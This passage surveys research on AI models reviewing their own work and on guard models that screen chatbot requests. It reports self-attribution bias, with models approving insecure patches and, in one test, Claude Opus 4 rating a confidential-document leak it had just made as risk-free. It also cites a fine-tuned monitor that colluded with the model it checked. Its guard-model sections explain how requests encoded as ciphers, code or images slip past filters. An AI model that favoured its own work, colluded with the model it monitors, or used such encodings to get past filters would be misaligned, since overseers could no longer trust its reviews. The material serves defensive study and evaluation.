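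In the tests so far, the model reviewed its code outside the conversation in which it had written it. In practice, programmers often ask a coding assistant for a change and then ask, in the same conversation, whether the change is good. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to judge an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

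In March 2026 they compared three ways of asking for a rating. In the fresh-context version, the code appears in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the later-turn version, the code appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-response version, the model writes the code and rates it in a single reply. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on four main datasets:

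- **Code correctness:** Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests provided the right answer.
- **Code risk:** The researchers planted comments in the source files that urged the model to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
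- **Prepared computer tasks:** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. The researchers supplied these actions, so they were not the model's own.
- **Office email:** A model handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents.

The clearest figures come from GPT-5's patches in the code-correctness set. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, so a working patch almost always got a better rating than a broken one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the later-turn version and 0.89 in the same-response version because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would have stayed the same and a stricter threshold would have corrected for the increase.

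On one of the code-risk tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In the office emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The AUROC of 0.99 is so high that most of the broken patches must have been easy to recognise in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues had chosen bugs that a weaker model failed to fix, and each model wrote its patch in a single attempt. Only the code-correctness set had tests to show which ratings were right. In the other sets, the bias is a shift away from the fresh-context rating, which could itself be wrong. The researchers also note that they did not study long, multi-step sessions, in which coding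 agents now do much of their work.

### Why position matters more than a statement of authorship

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only the stated author: the model itself, another model or no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation.

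Position is not the whole explanation either. When the researchers put another model's patch in the same place, the bias was usually much smaller or absent. For the coding tasks, the pattern was roughly this:

| | In a fresh context | As the model's own earlier reply |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model wrote | Little sign of bias | Ratings too generous |
| Code another model wrote | Little sign of bias | Mostly little sign of bias |

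The bias occurs mainly when the model wrote the code itself and the code appears where the model's own output would normally appear. In the prepared computer tasks, however, ratings shifted even though the actions came from elsewhere. The follow-up question alone can't explain the bias, because it would then have raised ratings for another model's code as well.

Nobody has established the mechanism. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave as a coherent agent may distort its evaluations. A model can judge code independently of a sentence saying who wrote it. But its own earlier reply is part of the text it is continuing, so a harsh verdict on code in that reply would be an abrupt shift. This hypothesis would explain why the wording matters so little.

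The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias was sometimes weaker after longer reasoning, but they doubt that more careful thought was the cause. Long reasoning also makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code, and that alone could weaken the bias. If the model starts from a distorted judgement, it may use the extra reasoning to support that judgement.

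These findings suggest that testing a monitor, meaning a model that checks actions for problems, on a fixed collection of examples by people or other models is convenient but can overstate how well it rates its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, the AUROC was still 0.99. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that asking for a rating in the same conversation is safe, but when GPT-5 rated the same patches, which it had written, the AUROC was 0.89 to 0.92. If the developer blocks any patch rated below 5, a broken patch that scores 4 in the test might score 6 when the monitor has just written it, and the system would let it through.

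A benchmark of code obfuscated with standard tools could mislead in the same way if the model will review its own code in the conversation where it wrote it. The easiest fix is to copy the code into a new conversation for review.

### Errors that models correct only for other people

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a larger effect of position by measuring something slightly different. Tsui inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. If the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model usually objects. If the model's own reply already contains that statement, the model often ends its turn without correcting it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

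blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

where success means reaching the right final answer. A model that succeeds 60% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 21% of the time when it is the model's own, has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. Across 14 open models that do not reason step by step before answering, the average was 64.5%. The errors were mostly in arithmetic and longer mathematical problems, and none of them involved code.

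The error was identical in both positions, so the models were often capable of correcting errors that they left in place. Tsui also found that adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word contains no information about the mistake. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples in which a model corrects itself reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, so they probably taught the model when to correct itself but very little new mathematics.

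A third experiment altered the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Tsui recorded the activations with the error in the user's message and with it in the model's own reply, and averaged the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while the model processed an error in its own reply made it treat the error more as if it had come from the user, and it corrected errors more often. A random change of the same size had much less effect. Tsui did this in two small models, so it is unclear whether large models work the same way. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in the same direction as the subtraction, so there must be more than one way to trigger a correction.

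The blind spot probably comes from training data. The typical answer in common fine-tuning datasets of example conversations has no words like "wait" or "hold on" that mark a change of mind, while the typical answer in datasets of reasoning models' output has dozens. Consistent with this, reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked models for a rating, which tests judging, while Tsui's models had to interrupt their own answers without being asked, which is closer to noticing. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably help, and that other people's code in the model's own turn usually caused no bias, whereas Tsui's inserted errors had a large effect even though they also came from elsewhere. Reasoning models get a lot of practice at interrupting themselves, which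 would help them with Tsui's task but not necessarily with a follow-up question about finished work.

Tsui's comparison also changes both whose message contains the error and whether the model starts a new turn. When the error is in the user's message, the model replies in a new turn, where it can simply solve the problem again from the start. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

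When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes they could have caught. The 4.3% to 10.8% range is a minimum, because models might have caught more with a better prompt. It still suggests that moving a mistake to a new position won't help much if the model made it through ignorance. Obfuscated code could pose the same problem, since a model that can't follow the code won't follow it any better in a new conversation.

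### Does a new conversation produce better reviews?

If position causes the bias, reviews in a new conversation should find more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had written 30 pieces of work: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The model reviewed every piece under four conditions, several times each:

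| | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session. It beat a single review in the original session by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer of the errors.

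An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of that condition appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them and excluded the run, after which the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The model also reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the new ones, which complicates the comparison. Using English might have improved its reasoning, but it also made its findings harder to match automatically with the Korean list of errors.

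This doesn't refute self-attribution bias, because the planted errors were not the model's own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues found much less bias towards work from elsewhere. Song also asked for a list of errors, which may be less open to bias than a rating. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewing in a new conversation is a sensible precaution, especially when the reviewer gives a score or an approval, but that it doesn't make a weak reviewer good.

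### Bringing in another model

A different model may catch errors that the writer tends to miss. In a follow-up with the same 30 pieces of work, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session with three outside reviewers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 alone was not significantly better than Claude, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better. But GPT-5.4 and Claude found partly different errors. Only 41% of the errors found by at least one of them were found by both.

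This made the two models more useful together. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a strong reviewer rather than mixing models.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two newer models as writer and reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted either the same code or a corrected version. Hidden tests decided whether the solutions worked:

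| Writer | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |

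GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes when it reviews its work separately. This is better evidence than a hit rate alone because the experiment also counted the working solutions that a reviewer broke, which is the most harmful kind of false alarm. But some of the fixes may come from a second attempt at the problem, since a reviewer could discard the solution and write a new one.

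How much an outside reviewer helped depended on how capable it was. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger programmer on these problems, improved GPT-5.5's solutions a little more than GPT-5.5 did by reviewing them itself. GPT-5.5 made Claude's solutions worse, breaking 13 and fixing 3. Claude had solved more of the problems, so GPT-5.5 was sometimes reviewing a correct answer to a problem it could not solve, and it may have mistaken an unfamiliar solution for a wrong one. A well-obfuscated program would put any reviewer in a similar position. Research on AI control also uses a weaker but trusted model to monitor code from a stronger model that may not be trustworthy.

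### Whether models recognise their own code

A model that could recognise its own code might favour it, even in a new conversation with no sign of who wrote it. If one copy checked another's work, the two might even collude. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models can recognise their own code, in experiments from March to September 2026. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5) solved short Python problems. In one task, each model saw a single solution and had to say whether it was the author.

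Plain accuracy would be misleading here because only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model could score 66.7% by always saying no. Barkhordar and Thapa used balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of own code claimed + share of others' code disowned)

GPT-5 never labeled a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts. It therefore scored 0% on its own code and 100% on the rest. The average of the two, its balanced accuracy, was 50%, the same as guessing. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead labeled most solutions as their own. Across all models and problem sets, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%.

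The models seemed more capable when they had to pick their own solution out of two, but their accuracy closely followed how often their own solution was the longer one, with a correlation of 0.93 across 14 such pairings. GPT-5, which writes much longer code than Grok 4 Fast, chose correctly 82% of the time against it, but always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, whose code was the shortest, was right only about 30% of the time. Most of the models apparently picked whichever solution was longer and better documented.

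To check this, Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and other annotations, standardised the formatting and replaced local names with meaningless ones. This is light layout obfuscation, although they did it for a different purpose. GPT-5's success at telling its own code from Grok 4 Fast's fell from 82% to 45%. Before the changes, when asked which of two solutions was better, Claude Haiku 4.5 had chosen its own over DeepSeek-V3's 12 percentage points more often than a neutral model did. This preference disappeared too. A conventional classifier, trained on examples, could still identify GPT-5's code in 93% to 96% of pairs, so the altered code still contained signs of its author, but the models didn't use them when asked.

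Models can fail to recognise their own code and still show the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which depends on the model having written the code. This is possible because a model can respond differently to familiar text without being able to report that the text is its own. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced models' preference for their own writing to familiarity, meaning that a model finds its own wording easy to predict. Neither study tested whether familiarity also explains self-attribution bias.

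When a model reviews obfuscated code in a new conversation, these results make favouritism an unlikely reason for a missed flaw, because obfuscation removes the cues that the models relied on. This may not hold for the strongest models, since GPT-5 was the only flagship among the five tested and the solutions were short. Training can also teach a model to recognise a particular model's code. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment in which a monitor, fine-tuned to recognise code from the model it was checking, could still collude with that model after the comments were removed.

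## Why guard models miss encoded requests that the main model can read

A reviewer that is less capable than the writer can do more harm than good, as when GPT-5.5 broke working solutions by Claude Opus 4.7. Companies that run chatbots often deliberately accept a similar imbalance by putting a guard model, a separate and usually much smaller classifier, in front of the main model to screen requests. Some people get harmful answers by encoding a request in a form that the guard passes and the main model understands. The guard is usually a different model from the main one, so it may simply be unable to read the request. The failure resembles the gap between writing and detecting obfuscated code only in that one part of the system can read what another part misses.

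### How an encoded request gets through

The usual arrangement has three steps:

1. The guard reads the user's request and labels it safe or unsafe.
2. If the label is "unsafe", the system returns a fixed refusal.
3. If the label is "safe", the main model receives the original request and answers or refuses it.

A guard model trained on harmful requests in plain language may judge a request by its surface form. If the same request arrives as a cipher, as code, in a rare language or as text inside an image, the guard may not flag it, and the main model may then work out the meaning and answer. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the decode gap.

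The gap matters only if the main model can read the encoding, and small models often can't. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests. In plain text, the models gave harmful answers to 22.87% of the requests. When the requests were encoded, the models misread 65.6% of them and gave harmful answers to only 0.13%. Mistral 7B, for example, answered an encoded request about hacking with a recipe for tomato sauce. The lower rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't show that encoding made the models safer. The automated judge may have counted too many answers as misreadings, and the test included no harmless encoded requests to show whether the models struggled with the encoding in general.

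Stronger models can also lose accuracy when questions are altered. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 hard science questions in two of the altered forms that attackers use. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The dangerous encodings are therefore those hard enough to defeat the guard but easy enough for the main model to follow.

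### Text inside images

If the guard can't read an encoded request, one remedy is to translate the request first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with five guards and two main models that accept both text and images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They put 100 harmful requests into eleven encodings, five text and six image. Before the guard judged a request, the main model transcribed any text in the image and restated the request in plain language without answering it. If the guard approved the restated request, the main model answered the original.

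Transcribing gives the guard input it didn't have, while decoding rewrites input it already had. Either step can raise the share of requests that a guard blocks, and a single before-and-after comparison can't show which one helped, so Zhang and colleagues measured the guards' verdicts after each step.

Four of the five guards read only text. When a harmful request was inside an image, they received only a harmless placeholder and blocked 0% of the requests. They blocked 67% to 90% once the requests were transcribed, so most of the misses occurred because the guards never received the requests. The fifth guard, GuardReasoner-VL, already reads images. As expected, transcription helped it much less, by 17 points compared with 69 to 84 for the other four.

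A more detailed run with the guard WildGuard separated the steps further, although here WildGuard blocked 9% of the harmful requests at the start:

| What WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The original text only | 9% | 0% |
| An exact transcript of the image | 92% | 69% |
| The transcript, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| The transcript, decoded into plain language | about 69% | about 48% |

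WildGuard caught the most harmful requests when it was given the exact transcript, and did worse when the transcript was decoded. The transcript kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, the decoded version 40% and the reworded version 25%. Rewriting probably removed words that WildGuard relied on. With decoding, WildGuard blocked 27 percentage points more of the harmful requests than with plain rewording, and only 2 points more of the harmless ones. The researchers could not confirm this on InternVL3, because it copied the text even when asked to reword it.

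### The cost in harmless requests

The harmless requests in this experiment came from a benchmark of requests that look suspicious, so guards would block a smaller share of ordinary traffic. The comparison between guards is still informative, because they all read the same kinds of transcript from the same main model. These are the changes in percentage points after transcription:

| | Increase in harmful requests blocked | Increase in harmless requests blocked | Difference |
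|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 70 | 9 | 61 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 | 43 |
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 | 15 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 | −11 |

With transcripts, LlamaGuard-3 flagged 70 points more of the harmful images and 9 points more of the harmless ones, while WildGuard's rates rose by 84 and 69 points. A deployer who saw only the first column would choose WildGuard. The last column roughly measures how much better each guard became at telling harmful images from harmless ones. By this measure, LlamaGuard-3 made good use of the transcripts, but WildGuard and Qwen3Guard mostly blocked whatever looked suspicious once they could read it.

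An attacker can also try several encodings, so Zhang and colleagues count a request as successful if any of the eleven gets a harmful answer. If B is the set of requests, and s_a(b) is 1 when encoding a works on request b and 0 when it doesn't, then

combined success = (1/|B|) · Σ_b max_a s_a(b)

If each of four encodings works on a different one of ten requests, the average success rate is 10%, but someone who tries all four gets answers to 40% of the requests, which is the combined rate. In practice, with the best guard and no translation, the average success rate was between 17% and 20%, but the combined rate was 66% on Qwen2.5-VL and 82% on InternVL3.

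Transcription and decoding barely improved the combined rate, so the researchers added a third step, re-screening. The guard now judged both the decoded request and the text from before decoding, and blocked the request if either one looked harmful. These are the results for two guards with Qwen2.5-VL:

| | Guard alone | With transcription and decoding | With re-screening as well |
|---|---|---|---|
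| WildGuard: harmful requests that succeeded | 77% | 68% | 43% |
| WildGuard: harmless requests refused | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3: harmful requests that succeeded | 66% | 78% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3: harmless requests refused | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

The refusals include the main model's own, which came to 25.8% without a guard. With every step in place, the system with WildGuard refused five out of six harmless requests, yet 43% of harmful requests still succeeded. The system with LlamaGuard-3 was more usable, but about half of harmful requests succeeded.

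Each added step gives the guard more text to flag, including harmless text that looks suspicious, while the attacker needs only one encoding that still works. Changing the guards' thresholds reduced either false alarms or missed attacks but increased the other.

Zhang and colleagues report that none of their 30 configurations brought combined success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests. However, none of the 30 reached 40% at any refusal rate, since the lowest success rate was 43%. Some variations outside the 30 did get below 40%. Two different wordings of the decoding instruction reached 39% and 28%, the latter with 78.5% of harmless requests refused. Adding a second defence, which paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote, reached 30% with 84% refused. The researchers describe the trade-off as a pattern in the settings they tried, not a proven limit.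 Individual success rates moved by up to 10 points when they repeated the experiment.

### Code that the guard could already see

The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests in code form. Hidden text can't explain this drop, because the guards could see the whole text of the coded requests.

LlamaGuard-3 was the exception, blocking 94% of harmful requests in both forms. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in code form, compared with 10% in plain text, so the gap between its hit rate and its false-alarm rate fell from 84 points to 33. It seems to have kept its hit rate partly by treating the code form itself as suspicious, much as the models in Böke and Torka's experiment flagged safe functions after obfuscation.

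Decoding the code-form requests made the problem worse. After the main model restated them in a sentence or two, the guards blocked only 18% to 27%. LlamaGuard-3's block rate with Qwen2.5-VL fell from 94% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the harm lies in what the code would assemble, which a short prose description can leave out.

Code-form requests largely determined the overall result for transcription and decoding. The two steps lowered the success rate of nine of the eleven encodings but raised that of code-form requests from 36% to 52%. They produced no statistically significant improvement in any of the ten pairings of guard and main model after correction for the number of tests, but would have done so in nine if code had been excluded. Re-screening brought the rate for code back down to 32%, because the guard again had access to the text that decoding had removed.

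### DecipherGuard and its false alarms

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, combined decoding with extra training and got much better results. They altered each of 1,879 harmful requests in ten ways, producing 18,790 altered versions. LlamaGuard blocked 81.64% of the originals and 57.48% of the altered versions. The blocking rate of OpenAI's moderation tool fell further, from 76.64% to 39.19%.

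DecipherGuard first checks whether a request uses one of three kinds of encoding, and uses ordinary software to reverse any it finds. It then passes the result to a version of LlamaGuard that the researchers fine-tuned on altered requests. It blocked 94.05% of the altered requests in the test set. The improvement was largest on the three encodings:

| | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A standard text encoding | 2.55% | 98.74% |
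| A simple cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| A less widely supported language | 32.73% | 76.33% |

The other seven alterations include code, role-play and other set templates, so the overall figure of 94.05% doesn't measure only decoding. On the test set, plain LlamaGuard blocked 57.65%. Decoding alone raised this to 76.23%, and fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.31%. Adding decoding to the fine-tuned guard raised the rate by less than 2 points.

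Yang and colleagues tested the guards on altered harmful requests, but measured false alarms only on 2,000 harmless requests in plain English. DecipherGuard blocked 1.12% of these and LlamaGuard 0.13%. A guard could therefore do well in these tests just by blocking anything that looked altered. Fine-tuning may have encouraged this, because every training example was an altered request labeled "unsafe". The researchers acknowledge that harmless encoded or non-English requests could give different results, and leave this to future work.

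They summarise performance with a score that combines the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

score = √(h · (1 − f))

DecipherGuard's score is √(0.9405 × 0.9888) ≈ 0.96. If it blocked half of all harmless encoded requests, its score on encoded requests would be only about 0.69, and the published results don't rule out a block rate that high.

The test requests also overlap with the training data. The researchers split each of the ten types of altered request separately, using 10% for fine-tuning and 80% for testing. If those splits were independent, a test request had about a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of also appearing in the training data in at least one of its nine other forms. The guard may therefore have recognised some requests by their content. The experiment did not include any type of alteration missing from the training data.

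False-alarm rates for the same guard can differ widely. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system with LlamaGuard-3 refused 83.4% of a set of ordinary harmless requests, while Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.13% on a similar set. The two sets are too similar to explain the gap, so at least one of the figures probably reflects how the researchers set up the guard.

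### Missing input or lower capability

A guard may miss an encoded request that the main model can read for at least three reasons: it may not have received the relevant content, it may be too weak to read it, or it may have read it and still returned "safe". Only the third case resembles a model failing to use information it already has.

Missing input clearly explains why guards miss the requests in images in *Blind, Not Weak*. It may also matter when a guard sees a reply without the request that produced it. Anthropic's earlier screening system used separate classifiers for requests and replies, and attackers could get the main model to disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the request. People trying to break the systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and 2 in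 226,000 on the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could easily be luck, because the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts.

The results on code point to lower capability. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared small guards with o3, a much larger OpenAI model that reasons before it answers:

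| | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests in code form flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 97% to 99% | 14% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | about 35% to 56% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 1% to 10% | 5% |

LlamaGuard caught harmful requests almost as often as o3 when they were written plainly, but far less often when they were in code form or split into smaller parts. Both models saw the same text, so o3 probably did better because it is better at working out what such requests mean. But Xin and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in code form, so o3 could have flagged nearly everything in that form. PromptGuard, another guard model in the comparison, flagged every plain request, harmful or harmless.

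A more capable guard is slower. Screening with o3 took about 7 seconds per sample, while LlamaGuard needed about 0.03 seconds. A faster option is to screen the reply as well as the request, since the main model may have decoded the request by then. When GPT-4o received requests in code form, LlamaGuard flagged 39% of the requests but 85% of the replies.

Lower capability can also lead to false alarms. Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in an easier chemistry test and 26.05% in a harder one, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection, so the researchers attribute the errors mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

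In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the third reason, that a guard reads a harmful request and passes it anyway. They used the activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe learned to distinguish harmful from harmless unencoded requests, and they then applied it to requests in 19 encodings. If the probe detects harmful content but the guard returns "safe", the guard seems to have represented the content without acting on it.

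After the researchers controlled for request length and for requests repeated from training, the probe seemed to work on only 3 encodings for one guard and 4 for the other, down from 17 and 12 under a standard significance test. The earlier counts were inflated because the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, which the probe was partly measuring, and because the probe could recognise individual requests from its training data. In the largest early result, Llama Guard 3 appeared to read a cipher but still let through 77% of the harmful requests written in it. However, the model from which Llama Guard 3 was built could not decode that cipher at all.

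The clearest remaining case was text mixed with invisible characters. Both guards blocked most harmful requests written this way, but Llama Guard 3 represented and still passed about 8 in 100, and WildGuard about 7. On true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100, and the probe results did not show whether the guards had read anything. The general models behind the two guards could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings, respectively, so the guards probably couldn't either.

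More training on verdicts might help a guard that represents the harmful content but fails to flag it, but it wouldn't help a guard that can't decode the request. The probe results show only a correlation, since the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the verdict changed. They cite a theoretical result that no filter much faster than the main model can separate every harmful prompt from every harmless one, so some prompts will always be readable only by the main model.

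### One model in both roles

To test whether a model fails to use an ability it has, researchers need the same model to both answer and screen the encoded requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues came close, because their main model wrote the plain restatements and then answered the originals. It could evidently recover the meaning of some harmful requests that it answered. But a separate guard judged the restatements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the main model would have classified them as harmful.

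In *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered the request while a second copy of the same model checked the request for harmful content or intentions. The system released the answer only if the second copy found no problem. Across several kinds of jailbreak, the check reduced success rates by an average of 65.7% for GPT-3.5 and 88.4% for GPT-4, to averages of 23.6% and 5.0%. The models could therefore recognise many harmful requests that they would otherwise have answered. In a test on 805 ordinary requests, the check had almost no effect with GPT-3.5 and lowered the share that got through by 2.77% with GPT-4. However, many of the jailbreaks were not encodings, so these averages do not measure how well the models recognise encoded requests.

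In June 2026, Yin and colleagues reported figures specifically for requests in code form, using Qwen2.5-72B both to answer requests and to check them. The defences they tested included the direct check from *SelfDefend* and their own method, DoubtProbe, which adds a comparison. In DoubtProbe, the model breaks the request into a structured description and then rebuilds the request from that description alone. If important parts go missing, the system treats this as a sign that something was hidden in the request. The model also judges the original request directly, and the system blocks the request if either check fails.

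| Qwen2.5-72B with | Code-form requests that succeeded | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Direct check | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| DoubtProbe | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The direct check stopped half of the code-form requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The model could recognise the harm in those requests but did not act on it when it was simply answering. A weaker guard can't explain this gap, because the guard and the answering model were copies of the same model. The other half of the requests got past both copies, so the direct check was not enough.

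DoubtProbe's 0.1% is harder to interpret. A request can lose content in the rebuilding step because it hides something harmful, or because its structure is complicated. None of the harmless requests were in code form, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations. Yin and colleagues got similar overall results with Llama-3.1-70B, but both models are much less capable than the best current models.

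A guard can also be a probe on the main model's activations. The probe can use whatever the main model has understood, so it doesn't have to decode an encoded request itself, as a separate classifier does. Anthropic's newer system uses a probe on Claude's activations to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the whole system adds only about 1% to the computation required. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, their probes did about as well as small separate classifiers, and the two together did better than either alone. But the published figures do not isolate encoded requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using what the main model has already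 understood.

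## Hints, reasoning and tools that improve detection

When one copy of Qwen2.5-72B checked requests for another, it stopped half of the code-form requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The checking copy needed no extra training, only a different instruction. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out an ability that a model already has through prompts, tools or more reasoning. Elicitation can help a reviewer tell bad code from good, or it can just lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging, as the hint did in the invented example where hits and false alarms both rose by 20 points.

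### A briefing on the disguise

In late October 2026, a software developer released a free tool for protecting commercial programs from analysis by language models. Within weeks, somebody was apparently trying it on banking malware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, tested whether the tool works. According to CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, an analysis agent studied two sample files that the tool's project had published as benchmarks. The agent received a briefing on the tool's techniques before one set of runs but not before the other. Both sets had fixed limits on tokens, responses and time.

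The agent recovered the key findings with or without the briefing. Without it, the agent reached the same core interpretation of the files but hit its cap (4 million tokens or 80 responses, whichever came first) before it finished writing its report, so the briefing saved work. SentinelLABS, in *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence*, likewise concludes that the tool slows analysis but doesn't stop it.

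The saving could still matter a lot in practice. An automated system that waits for a finished report would have received nothing from the unbriefed agent, and a company checking thousands of files can't give each one an unlimited budget.

Two files are a very small sample. The comparison also measured understanding, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It didn't test whether an agent would notice obfuscated code unprompted, because even the agent without a briefing knew that its job was to analyse a file, which is a hint.

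Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a similar success without a briefing. Microsoft asked Project Ire, its malware-classification agent, for a verdict on a malware sample. In a single run using a decompiler, the agent described what the program did function by function, including its obfuscation. The security company Acronis had published a human analysis of the same malware family, and the agent's description agreed with it. Most major security products did not yet flag this sample. However, this is one case that Microsoft chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails or how it treats harmless files.

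Telling a model that obfuscation is a bad sign is riskier than telling it how to see through the obfuscation. CBINEWS reports that SentinelLABS searched VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and found 210 files between 31 October and 17 November that matched a detection rule for the tool. At least five engines flagged each of 32 of these files as malicious. Some of the other 178 may be malware that the engines missed, but the tool's stated purpose is to protect commercial software. A model that treated the obfuscation as proof of malice would probably raise false alarms about legitimate users' software.

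### More time to reason

Earlier results on reasoning were mixed. When Davidson and colleagues let OpenAI's models reason for longer, the models accepted more true claims and more false ones, and Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias. But the models in those studies were mostly recalling facts or rating finished work. A reviewer looking for a bug may have to follow a value through several functions, so extra reasoning can help more.

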